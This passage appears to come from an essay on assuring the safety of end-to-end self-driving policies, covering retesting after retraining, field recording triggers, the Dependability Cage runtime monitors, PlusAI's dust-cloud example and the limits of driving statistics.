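No published rule seems to specify which triggering conditions a developer must retest after retraining a policy. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The site also lists "system updates and thresholds" among the working group's topics in May.

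Li and colleagues propose reporting rules for research that are a useful starting point. They recommend comparing each update with the deployed version in closed loop, counting the scenarios that change from pass to failure, and comparing this count with the difference between two random seeds. They also recommend keeping one group of scenarios out of training entirely.

Retesting a long list of conditions is practical if the developer accepts modest precision. Three hundred runs without a failure support the claim that a condition causes failure less than 1% of the time. Testing 500 conditions this way takes 150,000 runs. One hundred machines would finish in about two weeks at 13 minutes per run, the time Foster and colleagues needed in CARLA. But a failure rate just below 1% would be far too high for a common condition such as rain. A developer with limited time should therefore test common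 and severe conditions more thoroughly, along with any that the previous version barely passed.

### What the vehicle can record

Clause 13 of the standard covers what to observe in operation and how to evaluate and resolve the issues found. A car with a monolithic policy can record its sensor data, planned trajectories, commands and software version. It can't keep all of this data, since the sensors in one German research project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, according to Aslam and colleagues. The developer therefore has to choose which events make the car save a recording, such as a driver's intervention, hard braking or disagreement with a separate safety channel.

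A failure can occur without any of these events. If the car runs a red light at an empty junction, it may not brake hard, the driver may not notice, and a safety channel that checks only for obstacles will find none. Developers should also save random samples of ordinary driving, which can reveal such violations and show how common each condition is. Suppose 9 of 12 cases of needless braking occurred when the sun was low. If the sun is low for 5% of the distance driven, the rate of needless braking is about 57 times as high as in other driving. If it is low for 75% of the distance, the two rates are equal.

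To identify a triggering condition from these events, engineers label the recordings by hand or with a separate detector and look for features the events share. They then test each suspected feature by removing it from a reconstructed scene.

### The Dependability Cage

Grieser, Zhang and colleagues proposed a separate safety channel for end-to-end driving in *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (2020). The channel defines a safe zone around the car that changes with speed and steering angle. According to Aslam and colleagues, earlier work used this zone to monitor the whole driving system, for example by checking the zone for obstacles. A car that travels at 10 m/s, responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop, so an obstacle 10 metres ahead should trigger an alarm. This check suits a monolithic policy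 because it needs only the car's motion and an independent measurement of distance.

The 2026 version, the Connected Dependability Cage, monitors perception instead. One monitor compares the objects that different AI models detect within the safe zone, and the other checks for unfamiliar objects or behaviour. Aslam and colleagues demonstrated the two monitors separately in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3.

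In the first demonstration, a box on the road had a poster of a car attached to it. The camera model classified it as a truck, but the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, the monitor could detect the disagreement but had no majority to determine which model was right.

In the second, a person lay in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, stopped the car and saved the recording. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model on this recording, it recognised the pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered an emergency stop. They present this as an improvement, but since the person was still lying in the road, it is one only if the normal driving system now stops by itself, and they don't report whether it does. They also don't report whether retraining made the model worse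 at detecting anything else, and they had not yet validated the switch to the backup perception system.

A monolithic policy has no object list for the first monitor to compare. Its developer could run a separate detector alongside it and check whether the planned path passes through a detected object. This check would be closer to the 2020 approach.

### PlusAI's dust cloud

*PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*, by Lathi and Dingli, describes how a field event could become a named triggering condition at PlusAI, a company that develops self-driving trucks. In its example, dust from a construction site briefly obscures the lane, and the truck slows more than necessary. Engineers record "wind-blown dust cloud" as a new triggering condition and identify the functional insufficiency as a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of a solid obstacle in certain dusty conditions. They then update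 their STPA model and use the scenario in simulation and software improvements. The example is the company's illustration of its own process and gives no date, place or measurements.

Engineers can make this diagnosis only if they can read the system's estimate of an obstacle and see that it was too high. If a monolithic policy slowed in the same place, they could still identify the dust cloud as a potential triggering condition and test it by removing the dust from a reconstructed scene. But the policy might have slowed because it could no longer see the lane markings, or because human drivers in its training data slowed in dust.

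The wrong diagnosis could make the truck more dangerous. If engineers train the policy to drive through dust without slowing, it may hit a vehicle hidden behind the cloud. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns crashes in which airborne dust or glare reduced visibility, so this danger is realistic. A safer requirement would specify how far the truck must be able to see at each speed. Engineers can test that requirement without knowing why the truck slowed.

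### Can driving statistics replace the search for causes?

If a car crashes less often than human drivers, knowing the cause of each remaining failure may seem unnecessary. Regulators license people without understanding how their brains process a junction. Statistical evidence also accumulates quickly after deployment. A million cars each driving 30 kilometres a day would cover the 6 million kilometres in the earlier example in less than five hours. ISO is drafting recommended practices for this kind of retrospective safety assessment.

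Before deployment, the developer has far less data. Popov and colleagues give a German target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, based on the average human driver, and consider it impractical to prove safety by trial driving alone. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of driving without an accident. A hundred cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need just over a year. If the developer retrained the policy every two months, it would replace each version before completing the test.

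The developer could give the new version partial credit for the distance the previous version drove. Suppose the new version needs 6 million kilometres and the old one drove 20 million without an event. If each old kilometre counts as a fifth of a new one, 2 million remain, and if it counts as a tenth, 4 million remain. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for using knowledge from earlier versions, and they warn that even small changes to a system can make that knowledge unrepresentative. In Li and colleagues' experiments, so many scenarios changed after one update that there is good reason to give little credit.

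New places cause a different problem. The overall rate of hazardous behaviour is

rate = Σ f(c) · P(H | c),

where f(c) is how often the car meets condition c per kilometre, and P(H | c) is the probability that it then behaves hazardously. Driving statistics measure the sum. If a car meets a dust cloud once every 100,000 kilometres and brakes dangerously in a tenth of them, dust causes one dangerous braking per million kilometres. In a desert region where dust is 100 times as common, it causes one every 10,000 kilometres. A developer who knows about the dust can predict this before sending cars there, but one who knows only the overall rate can't.

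Retraining changes the probability of hazardous behavior under a given condition, P(H | c), while moving to a new region changes how often the condition occurs, f(c). In both cases, the developer can use a list of known conditions to decide what to check before relying on the hazard rate measured earlier. The list can't replace driving statistics, because it omits what undiscovered conditions contribute to the rate. Only representative driving includes those conditions, and Betschinske and colleagues found no method that could fully replace it.
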